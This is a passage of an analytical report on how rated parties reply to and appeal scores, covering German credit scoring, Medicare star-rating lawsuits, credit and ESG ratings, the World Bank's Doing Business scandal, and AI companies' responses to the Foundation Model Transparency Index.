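In February 2025, the Court said what a good explanation looks like. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on the case, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the agency owed her a better explanation, but the authority responsible for enforcing that ruling decided that the agency had done enough, although it had told her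 nothing more. She went back to court, and the judge asked the CJEU what explanation the agency owed her.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a credit agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data to reach her result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people couldn't use either. The Court suggested that an agency might tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is the information Adler lacks. If her lender had to tell her that a limit of $5,000 would have lifted her score above the pass mark, she would know that her dispute was worth pursuing.

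The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access to information that would reveal a company's trade secrets. A company that considers part of an explanation secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much she may see. A law firm writing on Mondaq expects questions about when and how companies should do this, and more work for the authorities.

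This is a better answer to secrecy than the one in the Houston case, because the customer may see part of the secret. But the authority or court decides only what to disclose, not whether the score is right. If it decides that the weights must stay secret, the customer still can't check whether the agency applied them correctly.

Some German judges went further than the CJEU in the customer's favour. In April 2025, a court in Bayreuth held that a credit agency must explain which data affect a score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrecy was no defence (Gesetze Bayern, 2025).

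### Proving that the score mattered

If, as the Court reasoned, a score is a decision only when somebody relies on it heavily, a person may have to prove that reliance before she can get an explanation. Four people who had asked SCHUFA about their scores in 2023 ran into this problem in October 2026. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside the judgments a Dresden appeal court had given in their favour because the Dresden judges had not established whether the scores had harmed the claimants.

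The federal judges made the proof fairly easy, though. A claimant needs to show only that SCHUFA sent her score to a company and that the company turned her down around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA shows otherwise. This is sensible because SCHUFA can ask its customers how they use the score, while a refused applicant can only guess. The judges also thought SCHUFA's replies from 2023 inadequate. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil*, those replies listed scores, rating levels and probabilities in a table and referred people to the internet for the rest.

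Under this ruling, someone who only suspects that her score is wrong still has to wait until a company rejects her. That is a bad time to start disputing the data, especially if she needed the flat or loan that week.

New legislation has since improved her position. A German law implementing the EU's revised directive on consumer credit took effect on 20 November 2026 and replaced the country's rules on scoring. Reuters says the new right to an explanation doesn't depend on being refused credit. *Verbraucher aufgepasst*, on the financial site finanzen.net, describes a duty to explain the most influential criteria when a score decisively influences a company's decision, so people may still argue about which scores qualify. Borrowers can also ask for a person to review an automated credit check.

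The law also restricts what a score may contain. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* lists age, sex, name, social media data, bank account movements and address data among the information that credit agencies can no longer use. Agencies must also be able to show, by a recognised statistical method, that the data they use matter for the result. Unlike Adler, a borrower who thinks a criterion is irrelevant now has a legal standard to appeal to.

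In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed relaxing Article 22 so that a company could use an automated decision for a contract even where a person could have made it. The German judges were still applying the CJEU's reading of the existing articles in October 2026.

### A score that people can add up

SCHUFA replaced its main score on 17 March 2026. The old score used about 250 criteria. In a lecture reported by Universität Hohenheim, SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, had defended the secrecy of the old score's formula on competitive grounds. The new score adds up points for twelve criteria, and SCHUFA says people can calculate it from their own data without statistical knowledge. *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) lists the points for each criterion.

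| Criterion | Most points | How to get them |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 264 | No default on file |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards | 117 | Few or none in a year (three or more earn 0) |
| Inquiries from outside banking | 99 | At most one in a year (four or more earn 0) |
| Time at current address | 94 | 20 years or more |
| Age of oldest credit card | 81 | The older the better |
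| Age of oldest bank contract | 69 | The older the better |
| New instalment loans | 66 | None in a year |
| Longest time left on an instalment loan | 61 | No loan, or at most three years left |
| Mortgage | 55 | A current mortgage or a guarantee |
| Identity check | 38 | A bank, for example, has checked the person's identity |
| Age of newest credit line | 36 | No credit line, or one older than two years |
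| Loan record | 19 | An instalment loan repaid as agreed (no loan earns 9) |

The maximum points add up to 999, the top of the scale. The lowest score is 100, because a person who has settled a default gets at least 100 points for the first criterion and can get zero for everything else. A person with an unpaid default gets no score.

With this table, a person can work out how many points an error takes off their score before disputing it, without needing an explanation first. Suppose a shop has wrongly reported that a customer defaulted on a debt and settled it two years ago. She gets 152 points for payment defaults when she should get 264. If her score is 660, she can tell SCHUFA that it should be 772. *Neuer SCHUFA-Score stuft viele Verbraucher deutlich schlechter ein*, on the advice site gegen-hartz.de, lists scores from 642 to 708 as "acceptable" and those from 709 to 775 as "good",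 so the correction would move her up a class.

The table also shows choices that people can now criticise. Someone who moves after 20 years in one place loses 94 points, which could take her from 800 ("excellent") to 706 ("acceptable") even if she has never paid a bill late. Someone who has just settled a default but has full marks on everything else gets 835 and is still "excellent". SCHUFA may have good statistical grounds for this, but outsiders couldn't ask about them until it published the points.

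### What publishing the points has not settled

Complaints from the first months show that a correctly calculated score can still leave people dissatisfied. The German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) analysed cases from its members' advice centres between March and May 2026. Its report, *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), describes a man with more than €300,000 in readily available money and no debts whose score was 695. Another man asked for a review and was told only that his score was correct and that SCHUFA could not change it. This is accuracy in the narrow sense of the Houston case, meaning that SCHUFA had applied its own method properly.

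Several people couldn't get errors in their data corrected easily either. One disputed SCHUFA's record of how long he had lived at his address, and SCHUFA asked him for an official certificate that he would have to pay for. Another wrote in early April and had heard nothing by 3 May. The federation selected striking cases, so they don't show how common such trouble is, but they do show that a simple formula doesn't help much if nobody handles disputes properly.

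SCHUFA may have to drop the address criterion. The new law bans address data from scores but doesn't specify whether the length of time at an address counts as address data, so regulators and courts will have to decide. Without that criterion, the maximum score would be 905, and SCHUFA would have to rescale the points or move its class boundaries.

The score people check may also not be the one a company used. SCHUFA says about a quarter of the companies that bought its old industry scores now use the new one, and it has given the rest until the end of 2028 to switch. It also sells a mortgage score that consumers can't see in its app. Mittelstand Nachrichten's *Schufa-Transparenzoffensive*, which relays reporting by the Süddeutsche Zeitung and the broadcaster NDR, says SCHUFA sends this score to companies about 300 times a week, compared with about 300,000 times for the new score. Though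 the mortgage score is used far less, the stakes are much higher in a mortgage than in a phone contract. SCHUFA promises to show consumers the score once it becomes relevant to borrowers.

The old scores remain in use, so SCHUFA is adding explanations to them too. UA.News' *Schufa to update old credit scores under new data protection rules*, citing Der Spiegel, says that the free copy of a person's data will include the scores sent to companies in the past 12 months, the data behind them, the most heavily weighted criteria and an indicator of how well the score predicts. The change applies to scores that companies request from 20 November 2026.

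### Did simplicity cost accuracy?

A score with twelve criteria might predict defaults less well than one with 250. SCHUFA reports that about 83 per cent of people stayed in the same class after the change, 9 per cent moved up and 8 per cent moved down, though their data had not changed. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, so around five million may have moved down. These figures don't show whether accuracy suffered, because they compare the new score with the old one, not with what people went on to repay. The people who moved down may have been riskier than the old score suggested, or the new score may be unfair to them.

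A proper test would follow the people whose class changed and count their defaults over a year or two. If those who moved down default more often than those who moved up, the new score is better at telling these groups apart. SCHUFA has the records to do this and could publish the result.

Some changes probably improved the score. The old bank score gave inquiries a weight of 40 per cent, and SCHUFA says it has halved that, partly because comparison websites now trigger inquiries when people are only looking for a cheaper card. Several inquiries within 28 days now count as one. In the table, the two inquiry criteria make up 216 of the 999 points, or 22 per cent, which fits SCHUFA's account.

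Evidence from the United States also suggests that simple credit models can be as accurate as opaque ones. In 2018 FICO ran a contest on explaining models that predict whether homeowners will repay a line of credit. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and her colleagues entered a model that people could follow in full. Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin later wrote that it was about as accurate as the best opaque models they had tried. One data set doesn't prove that the same would be true for SCHUFA, but it is a good reason not to assume that a simpler model must be less accurate.

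The points in the simple table come from SCHUFA's own statistics on who repaid, which nobody outside can check. A borrower can confirm that 20 years at one address earns 94 points, but not that 94 is the right number. In conference slides, the law lecturer Katrin Blasek (2025) welcomed the clearer criteria but asked whether people were moving "from one black box into the next". Readers can likewise see SaferAI's published weights but can't confirm that they are right.

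### Reasons that are true and no use

A list of reasons helps borrowers find factual errors because it shows them where to look. Ruth Adler might never have opened her file if the notice hadn't listed a late payment. But a reason can be true and still give the borrower nothing to act on. For a 22-year-old, "Accounts opened too recently" simply reflects her age. One young man in the German federation's report complained that SCHUFA was treating the ordinary circumstances of his age as risks.

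Other true reasons encourage people to act against their own interests. Borrowers told the advice centres that they felt unable to switch to a cheaper bank account or phone contract because it might lower their score. A reason can also be true but not decisive. If Adler paid off her card and still fell two points short because of her recent applications, following the advice implied by the notice would have cost her $1,800 and gained her nothing.

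Defenders of reason lists can answer that the American rules exist to expose discrimination as well as to give advice, and that a lender can't easily conceal discrimination in a score if it must name the factors it used. Reasons that don help the applicant can also help others. A person who asks what her flat has to do with her finances won't get her score changed, but a consumer federation can collect many such questions and take them to a regulator. The German ban on address data shows that legislators sometimes agree that a factor should not count, however well it predicts.

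This defence is right about groups, but it does little for a borrower who needs a loan this month. She needs to know what would have changed the result, as the CJEU suggested, and she needs someone at the bank who is allowed to depart from the score. If the reason given were "accounts opened too recently", she could then show that person five years of rent payments. More detailed reasons would not help her get the loan if nobody at the bank could act on her reply.

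Accurate reasons for a score would help AI developers more than they help borrowers, because developers control most of what safety raters criticise. Northmere can add a threshold for halting development to its policy, but a borrower cannot make a bank account older. The exceptions are criteria that conflict with how a company works. A rater might mark down a developer such as Mistral for not monitoring how people use its models. The reason would be accurate, because a developer cannot monitor copies that people run on their own computers. Mistral could improve that mark only by giving up open release, so it would have to contest the criterion itself.

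## Reply and appeal when organisations are rated

Disputes between raters and health insurers, banks or governments are the closest comparison to an AI company contesting a safety grade, because these organisations have lawyers, statisticians and their own records. A borrower with a wrong credit score rarely has a lawyer, because the sum in dispute is seldom worth hiring one. American health insurers have fought hardest, because the amount of public money they receive depends on a federal agency's ratings.

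### How a Medicare plan gets its stars

Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Its members can join a private Medicare Advantage plan, and the government pays the insurer to cover them. Each October the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, publishes a rating of one to five stars for every plan.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Elevance Health, Inc. v. Becerra*, counted 42 measures behind the 2024 ratings, from how well patients keep up their medication to how call centres treat members. CMS combines them in three steps:

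1. It gives each plan a raw score on each measure.
2. It converts each raw score into whole stars, using four dividing lines called cut points. For diabetes medication in 2024, the cut points were 80, 85, 87 and 91 per cent, so a plan with 86 got three stars and a plan with 91 got five.
3. It takes a weighted average of the stars and rounds it to the nearest half star.

The second step is the most complex. Except for measures based on one set of patient surveys, CMS sets the cut points at natural gaps between the plans' scores. A plan's stars therefore depend on how every other plan did, just as Northmere's refusal score depended on its rivals under min-max scaling. To make the cut points more stable, CMS randomly divides the plans into ten groups, calculates the cut points ten times, leaving out a different group each time, and averages the results.

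Plans with at least four stars qualify for higher payments. The rating also affects how much of the difference an insurer gets back when it offers to cover people for less than the government's benchmark price. A plan that bids $100 per member below the benchmark gets back $50 with three stars, $65 with 3.5 or four, and $70 with 4.5 or five. A plan with fewer than three stars for three years in a row can lose its contract. Healthcare Dive cites an estimate that CMS paid at least $12.7 billion in bonuses in one year.

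Insurers see their ratings in preview periods before publication and can object to them. CMS also hears appeals about bonus payments, but its rules bar insurers from using those appeals to dispute the method or the cut points. Those disputes have to go to court, where the Administrative Procedure Act lets a judge set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or breaks the agency's own rules.

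### One rule and one telephone call

SCAN Health Plan, a nonprofit insurer based in California, had 4.5 stars from 2018 to 2023. In September 2023, CMS told it that its next rating would be 3.5. According to *SCAN Health Plan v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2024), a decision of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, part of the fall came from the way CMS combined two rules meant to keep cut points stable. The first stopped a cut point from moving more than five percentage points in a year. The second required CMS to remove extreme scores before calculating the cut points. Most extreme scores were very low, so removing them pushed some cut points up sharply.

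CMS wanted the second rule to take full effect at once, so it measured the five-point limit from what the previous year's cut points would have been without the extreme scores. Suppose a cut point was 80 last year, would have been 84 without the extreme scores, and comes out at 88 this year. A limit measured from 80 would hold the cut point at 85, but one measured from 84 allows up to 89, so the cut point is 88 and a plan with a score of 86 loses a star.

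Judge Carl Nichols ruled for SCAN because the regulation referred to the previous year's cut point, which any ordinary reader would take to mean the actual cut point. CMS had announced its different approach only in the text accompanying the rule. The correct calculation gave SCAN four stars and made it eligible for about $250 million more. Nichols did not have to decide whether CMS's statistics were sensible, and SCAN accepted that the agency could have written its approach into the rule. Elevance, a larger insurer, partly won a similar case that month. *UnitedHealthcare beats CMS in Medicare Advantage star ratings lawsuit* (Becker's) reports that CMS then recalculated the 2024 ratings for all plans.

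UnitedHealthcare's case concerned one telephone call. CMS pays contractors to ring insurers' call centres in foreign languages and see whether callers get help. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas in *UnitedHealthcare Benefits of Texas, Inc. v. Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2024), a French-speaking caller reached a French-speaking representative. A voice began to speak and cut out. Fifteen seconds later the caller said "Hello?" in English, then waited in silence until the call centre hung up after about eight minutes. CMS marked the call as unsuccessful. A single failure is enough to deny a call centre a fifth star on that measure. Several UnitedHealthcare plans shared the centre, and the lost star lowered the overall rating of several of them by half a star.

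CMS's published guidelines require the caller to ask an opening question once the call connects, and the representative to answer it. In UnitedHealthcare's case, the caller never asked the question, so Judge Jeremy Kernodle found that CMS had broken its guidelines. He also found that CMS had ignored this objection when UnitedHealthcare raised it in September 2024, because the agency had mostly repeated its previous reply. Ignoring the objection would only have required CMS to consider it again, and the agency could have reached the same result. Because CMS had also broken its guidelines, it had to recalculate the ratings without the call.

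The ruling came on 22 November, about two weeks before members had to choose their plans for the next year. CMS announced in January that it would appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Medicare Agency to Appeal UnitedHealth 'Star Rating' Decision* (2025). But it had already decided to give call-centre measures less weight from 2026, which helps insurers that lose points over an unlucky call more than any single lawsuit could.

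### A ten-thousandth of a star

Elevance went back to court over its 2025 ratings and lost. One of its contracts averaged 3.749565 and needed 3.75 to round up to four stars. Elevance argued that CMS should round first to two decimal places, giving 3.75, and then to the nearest half. In *Elevance Health, Inc. v. Kennedy* (2025), Judge Mark Pittman of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas called this double rounding and rejected it. He was right, because Elevance's method would only have moved the cutoff from 3.75 to 3.745, and another insurer would have fallen just short of that.

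Elevance's better argument was that its rating depended on chance. CMS uses a computer to shuffle the plans into ten groups, and the shuffle depends on a starting number, or seed. CMS always uses 8,675,309, a telephone number from a pop song. Elevance's statistician showed that a different seed could give the contract 3.769173, and therefore four stars. That is 0.019608 above its original score, or one fifty-first to six decimal places. A plan would gain that much if one measure with a fifty-first of the total weight went up by one star, so the different shuffle probably moved one cut point past one of Elevance's scores.

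The contract's overall score was 3.749565, which is 0.000435 below the boundary at 3.75. The statistician put the typical uncertainty in an overall score at 0.01, about 23 times that shortfall, so the score is almost as likely to belong above the boundary as below it. Pittman answered that the uncertainty should be compared with the 0.249565 between the score and 3.5. That is wrong, because whether chance decided the rating depends on how close the score was to 3.75.

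It is still unclear whether Elevance deserved four stars, because it never argued that most other seeds would have produced that rating. CMS could find out by running the calculation with 1,000 seeds and averaging the cut points. This would take some computer time and make the choice of seed almost irrelevant, though some contracts would still fall just short of a higher rating.

Pittman added that the process involves advanced statistics and is "not one which a federal court is well suited to second guess". Elevance's experts had recalculated its ratings under other assumptions, so the complexity was an obstacle for the judge rather than the company. An appeal can't succeed if the person hearing it won't review the calculations.

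A third insurer had a similar result in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. In *Alignment Healthcare, Inc. v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2025), Alignment objected to the removal of extreme scores, to unreliable survey answers and to the possibility that Spanish speakers had received surveys in English. Judge Christopher Cooper rejected these objections because CMS had explained its choices, and an agency's solution only has to be reasonable, not the best one. But he ordered CMS to remove two decisions on members' appeals from one plan's rating. In one, CMS had penalised Alignment for sending a dismissed case to the reviewer late, although the rules did not require Alignment to send it at all.

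Home Health Care News' *Judge Dismisses Humana's Medicare Advantage Star Ratings Lawsuit Against CMS* (2025) reports on Humana's first lawsuit, in which it complained that CMS had refused to share the data it needed to check why the cut points had risen. This was a serious objection, much like that of Houston's teachers, because an insurer can't recalculate a cut point from its own scores. The judge dismissed the case in July 2025 without ruling on the objection, because Humana had sued before CMS finished its internal appeal, which took about another six months. Humana had wanted an answer by December 2024, in time for its next bids. An insurer that waits for the appeal to finish may get its answer too late for its bids. A second lawsuit failed in October 2025, and Humana has appealed.

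### Clover and the lawsuits that followed

Until 2026, insurers mostly accused CMS of misapplying its own method. Clover, a smaller insurer, argued that CMS had no right to use many of the measures at all. According to Groom Law Group's *Oh My Stars A Federal Court Again Upends CMS's Medicare Advantage Ratings*, a federal judge in Georgia agreed on 27 May about ten measures, because they relied on kinds of data that the law does not let CMS use for ratings. She set aside ten more because CMS had adopted them without the legally required public consultation. Clover had 3.5 stars and wanted four, which it said were worth about $120 million. Without the 20 measures, its rating rose to 4.5.

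CMS then recalculated everyone else's 2026 ratings, but removed only measures with a doubtful data source and kept others that the judge had struck out for lack of consultation. It also promised that no plan would lose stars. Clover's rating was therefore based on different measures from its competitors' ratings. According to Fierce Healthcare's *SCAN Health Plan, Alignment Healthcare sue to challenge CMS' MA star ratings*, Elevance complained that this put it at a disadvantage where it competes with Clover for members, and said equal treatment would bring it $115 million more.

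The difference remains in the 2027 ratings, which CMS published in October 2026. Asianet Newsable's *HUM Stock Soars, ALHC Sinks As CMS Star Ratings Redraw 2028 Bonuses* reports that plans covering about 98 per cent of Clover's members have five stars without the 20 measures, and that Clover says they would have 4.5 with them. A pensioner who compares Clover's five stars with a rival's 4.5 can't tell from the stars that the two insurers were rated on different measures. The government has appealed, so Clover may lose its advantage.

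| Insurer and ruling | What it attacked | Result | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, June 2024 | How CMS applied the five-point limit | Won | 3.5 stars would have been 4 |
| UnitedHealthcare, November 2024 | One test call | Won | Half a star for several plans |
| Alignment, June 2025 | Statistical methods and two decisions on members' appeals | Lost on methods, won on the two decisions | CMS had to recalculate one plan |
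| Humana, July and October 2025 | Cut points, missing data and test-call policy | Lost twice | None |
| Elevance, August 2025 | Survey adjustments, rounding and the random seed | Lost | 3.749565 stayed at 3.5 stars |
| Clover, May 2026 | CMS's right to use 20 measures | Won, under appeal | 3.5 stars became 4.5 |

These results count against the strong version of the argument from complexity. Star ratings are among the hardest scores to follow, yet insurers contested them successfully, and to do so they needed a written rule to hold CMS to. CMS had put its method into regulations, a step it proposed in 2017 to give insurers more transparency and stability. If CMS had kept the freedom to adjust the method each year, SCAN would have had much less to rely on.

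A private AI rater is under no such law, and an AI company could not sue it for breaking its own published method, as SCAN sued CMS. But a rater could promise to recalculate a score whenever a company showed that the rater had departed from its method. That promise would cover the equivalents of most of the successful complaints in the table.

### Who can afford it, and who never sues

UA.News' *UnitedHealth challenges lowered Medicare Advantage ratings*, citing STAT News, reports at least 15 lawsuits over the 2027 ratings. Both very large and much smaller companies have sued. CVS says its ratings will cost it more than $2 billion in 2028 (Clough, 2026, *CVS Says Faulty Medicare Advantage Ratings Will Cost It $2B*), while a startup that sued has about $20 million at stake (Ferrarin, 2026, *Health Plan Startup Sues CMS Over 2-Star Medicare Rating*).

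Suing a rater makes sense only for organisations with a lot to lose. A $1 million lawsuit would be a reasonable bet if $20 million were at stake, but not if $200,000 were. The leading AI developers could easily afford to sue, but few could estimate how much they lose by getting a C instead of a C+. A small developer with a bad grade would probably do better to ask the rater to reconsider.

All of these insurers wanted more stars. None of the lawsuits came from a patient or taxpayer who thought a plan had too many, although the public pays the bonuses. CMS recalculated the 2026 ratings without lowering any of them, and Becker's *4 more Medicare Advantage contracts get 5 stars in revised ratings* reports that four contracts joined the original 18 with five stars. Ratings can be expected to drift upward like this when only the rated parties complain. CMS had a practical reason for its promise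 not to lower ratings, since insurers had already planned around the old ones, but the promise leaves mistakes in an insurer's favour uncorrected.

### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies such as S&P, Moody's and Fitch grade how likely companies and governments are to repay their debts. Under the EU's regulation on credit rating agencies, an agency must tell the issuer (the company or government it is rating) about a new rating and the main reasons for it, so that the issuer can point out factual errors. It must do this during the issuer's working hours and at least one full working day before publication. An agency must also consult publicly for a month before changing its methods significantly. If it discovers an error in its methods, it must correct the error and inform the regulator and the affected issuers.

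The regulation bars the regulator and all governments from interfering with the content of a rating or the method behind it. This protects agencies from ministers who dislike a rating, but it also means that an issuer with a good argument about the method cannot take it to anyone outside the agency. The large agencies hear appeals, usually when an issuer brings new information, but their own committees decide them.

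In the best-known use of advance notice, in August 2011, S&P showed the US Treasury a draft announcement that it was lowering the country's AAA rating. Treasury officials found within hours that S&P had overstated future deficits by about $2 trillion over ten years. S&P corrected the figure and published the downgrade the same evening, with more emphasis on political deadlock in Washington. In *Just the Facts: S&P's $2 Trillion Mistake* (2011), the Treasury complained that the agency had changed its main reason but kept its conclusion.

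S&P may have been right that its conclusion didn't depend on the number. But readers couldn't check this, because S&P's method didn't specify how much $2 trillion should matter, and a committee making an overall judgement can keep its conclusion after almost any correction.

American courts have mostly treated published ratings as opinions, which the First Amendment protects. In 1993, a school district in Colorado sold bonds without hiring Moody's to rate them. Moody's published a comment on them anyway, describing the outlook as negative because of the district's finances. Buyers cancelled their orders, and the district had to offer a higher interest rate. In *Jefferson County School District v. Moody's Investor's Services* (1999), the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit rejected the district's claim because the comment was too general to prove false.

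Raters that explain their scores in detail face more legal risk than those that don't. An agency that publishes 65 separate findings might get one of them wrong, while a vague impression contains nothing a court could find false. The risk is small for an honest rater, because American law makes it hard to win damages over a good-faith mistake about a matter of public concern.

Investors have sometimes had more success than issuers in challenging ratings. A group of Australian local councils bought complicated securities that S&P had rated AAA and lost most of their money. In 2012, the Federal Court of Australia found S&P liable, partly because it had not checked a crucial figure supplied by the bank that designed the product, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in 2014. This is a rare example of someone contesting a rating because it was too high, and the councils could do so only after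 they had lost the money. EU law lets investors and issuers claim damages if an agency breaks certain rules, deliberately or through gross negligence, in a way that affects a rating.

### Ratings of sustainability

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies differ far more between agencies than credit ratings do. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six ESG raters. The correlation between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, while credit ratings from different agencies correlate at above 0.9. To find out why ESG raters disagree, they sorted the raters' 709 indicators into common categories and split the disagreement into three parts.

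Raters disagree on scope when one covers a subject, such as lobbying, and another doesn't. They disagree on measurement when they use different indicators for the same subject. For example, one might judge a company's treatment of its workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of court cases that workers bring. Raters disagree on weights when they differ on how much each subject matters, for instance when one thinks lobbying matters less than human rights. Measurement accounted for 56 per cent of the disagreement, scope for 38 per cent and weights for 6 per cent.

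If AI safety ratings behave like ESG ratings, companies usually gain little by arguing about weights, except perhaps when scores are close. Small changes in SaferAI's weights, for example, reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI. When two raters reach very different results, the ESG figures suggest looking first at what each one measured.

Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, in which a rater that gave a company high marks in one category tended to give it high marks in the others, even where the categories had little in common. An analyst's general impression of a company may be influencing the separate marks. A company could contest each mark without addressing that impression, so raters would do well to have different people mark different categories.

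The EU's regulation on ESG ratings, 2024/3005, has applied since 2 July 2026. A provider must notify a company before issuing its first rating, in time for the company to report factual errors. The provider must also have a procedure for complaints, including those about how it applied its method to a particular company. Staff who had no part in the rating must investigate these complaints. A provider that combines environmental, social and governance factors into one rating must disclose their weights. As with credit ratings, the authorities may not interfere with the content of ratings.

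Rating providers that were already active in the EU had until 2 November 2026 to apply for authorisation, so there has been little time to test the complaints procedure. Advance notice will probably help less than its supporters hope. If one rater uses staff turnover to measure how a company treats its workers and another uses court cases, both figures can be correct, and the company has no factual error to report. A complaint that turnover is a poor measure is more promising, but the provider can consider it and still keep the indicator.

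### When the rated party has too much influence

From 2003 to 2020, the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments cared enough about their rank to change laws to improve it. Those governments also own and finance the World Bank.

In 2017, the World Bank was negotiating an increase in its capital and needed China's support. Chinese officials had complained that the Doing Business ranking did not reflect their reforms, and a draft of the next report put China 85th, down from 78th the year before. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (2021), which the law firm WilmerHale wrote for the Bank, found that after pressure from the Bank's leadership, staff went back over China's data, changed several answers in its favour and published its rank as 78th. It also found improper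 changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, disputed the findings about her part, and later kept her job as head of the International Monetary Fund after its board reviewed them.

The World Bank ended its Doing Business reports in September 2021, citing data irregularities and the conduct of some of its officials. Pressure on behalf of rated governments was one of several reasons, as critics had also long attacked the method.

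China's score changed after it objected and the rater reviewed the data, as in a successful appeal, but nobody had shown that the original answers were wrong. The staff knew which result their superiors wanted, and the countries that China overtook had no chance to respond. A rater that accepts private replies from companies risks making similar changes, especially if it depends on them for money or access. It can reduce the risk by publishing each reply and explaining what changed as a result and why. Some companies will then say less, but those with good evidence have little to fear from publication.

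A rater that keeps changing its method can look corrupt even if it is honest. Chile fell in the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking under one president and rose under her rival, and in 2018 the Bank's chief economist publicly suggested that politics might have played a part. Researchers at the Center for Global Development recalculated the ranking with a constant method and found that most of the movement came from changes in the method. An outside audit found no evidence that staff had targeted Chile. The suspicion was so damaging partly because the Bank had not published such a recalculation itself.

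### A dispute procedure without a law

Some companies grade other companies' cybersecurity by scanning what is visible from the internet, such as outdated software on a public server. They sell these grades mostly to businesses that want to check suppliers, and a supplier often learns about its grade only when a customer asks about it. A common mistake is to blame a company for a server that belongs to someone else.

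In 2017, large companies and rating firms agreed on the *Principles for Fair and Accurate Security Ratings*, which the US Chamber of Commerce published. Under these principles, rated organisations may challenge a rating and supply corrected data. Rating firms should have an appeals process and mark a rating as disputed while a dispute is open. They should give notice before changing their methods and explain how the change will affect existing ratings. A company's rating must not depend on whether it is a paying customer.

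Marking a rating as disputed is the most useful of these ideas, because it takes almost no effort and lets readers know about the objection before the rater has decided who is right. A company could abuse it by disputing everything, so a rater might reserve the mark for objections that name a specific error and include evidence. UnitedHealthcare's complaint about the French call would easily have qualified, and members choosing a plan that autumn would have known that half a star was in doubt.

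The principles are voluntary and provide no outside body to hear appeals. They work as long as customers prefer rating firms that follow them. A supplier with a wrong grade must first try to persuade the firm that set it. If that fails, the supplier can only explain itself to each customer in turn.

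## Reply and appeal procedures for AI safety scores

An AI company that disagrees with its safety grade can usually only write to the rater and hope for an answer, like a supplier with a wrong cybersecurity rating. The main exception is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose team has sent companies their draft marks before publication in all three editions and published figures on what happened next. The index measures disclosure, so its figures should be applied to safety scores with care, but they are the best evidence available on how AI companies use a right of reply.

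### Three rounds of replies

The index awards one point for each of 100 indicators that a company satisfies. In 2023, the team searched for public information on ten companies and sent each one its marks, with the sources and reasons. Companies had two weeks to object and could rely only on information that was public by 15 September. All ten answered. Eight contested a total of 70 marks and gained ten points, an average of 1.25 per company. The objections often showed that a company had misunderstood an indicator, and the team then improved the indicators' definitions and explanations.

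For the next edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked 19 companies to report on their own practices, and 14 did so. Companies could now disclose information they had never made public, and several weeks of emails and video meetings followed the reports. New information disclosed over the whole process accounted for an average of 14.2 points, about a quarter of the average score of 58.

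In 2025, companies had one week to give a first response, and many then had long email exchanges and meetings. According to Wan and colleagues, companies updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators on average and gained 9.71 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained the most, at 19 points. These averages can't cover all 13 companies in the index, because no whole number of points divided by 13 rounds to 9.71. The only group size that fits is seven, with a total gain of 68 points. Seven companies had written their own reports that year, so the averages almost certainly describe them.

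### Corrected mistakes and new disclosures

The gain of 1.25 points in 2023 is a fair measure of the team's mistakes because the evidence was fixed, and a mark could rise only if the team had overlooked or misjudged something. Ten wrong marks out of 800 is a low rate, although the companies had no reason to report marks that were too generous.

Corrected scoring mistakes account for only a small part of the 9.71-point gain in 2025. A company could also raise its score by filling a gap in its report, even if the team had scored the earlier version correctly. About half of the updates earned a point, compared with one in seven objections in 2023. If mistakes were as common as in 2023, more than eight of the 9.71 points came from companies explaining or disclosing more. This estimate is rough because more than half of the 2025 indicators were new.

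Whether a company disclosed something before or after seeing its draft score matters little in a transparency index. A company that publishes the cost of training its model because it got a zero has become more transparent and deserves the point. In a safety score, the timing matters a lot. Suppose Northmere learns from a draft that its policy lost 20 points for setting no threshold for halting development, and adds one the next day. Its policy mark would rise from 70 to 90 and its total from 59 to 65, a B, before anyone at the company had done anything differently. The rater could fairly note the new threshold and wait until the next edition to count it. But if Northmere had published the threshold months earlier and the rater had missed it, the rater should raise the grade to a B at once.

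Some companies use the reply to explain why they won't disclose something. Google argued in its 2025 report that publishing the amount of computing power used for a model could help competitors work out its methods. It scored zero on that indicator, but readers can see its reason beside the score. Anthropic used the same sentence about protecting its competitive position for 27 of the 100 indicators, which is less informative but still shows readers that it chose not to disclose the information.

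### Why companies that take part score higher

The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and the six that left the writing to the team averaged 25. Wan and colleagues give two explanations. Companies that write their own reports can include facts that outsiders could not find, such as how they organise their staff. They may also have been more open to begin with.

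The team tested the second explanation with six indicators based on public information, such as whether a company publishes its terms of use or a log of changes to its model. If writing a report explained the whole difference, the two groups should do equally well on these. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of six and the others 3.5, so the companies that wrote reports were somewhat more open to begin with. Because this gap is much smaller than the twofold gap in the total, taking part probably explains most of the difference.

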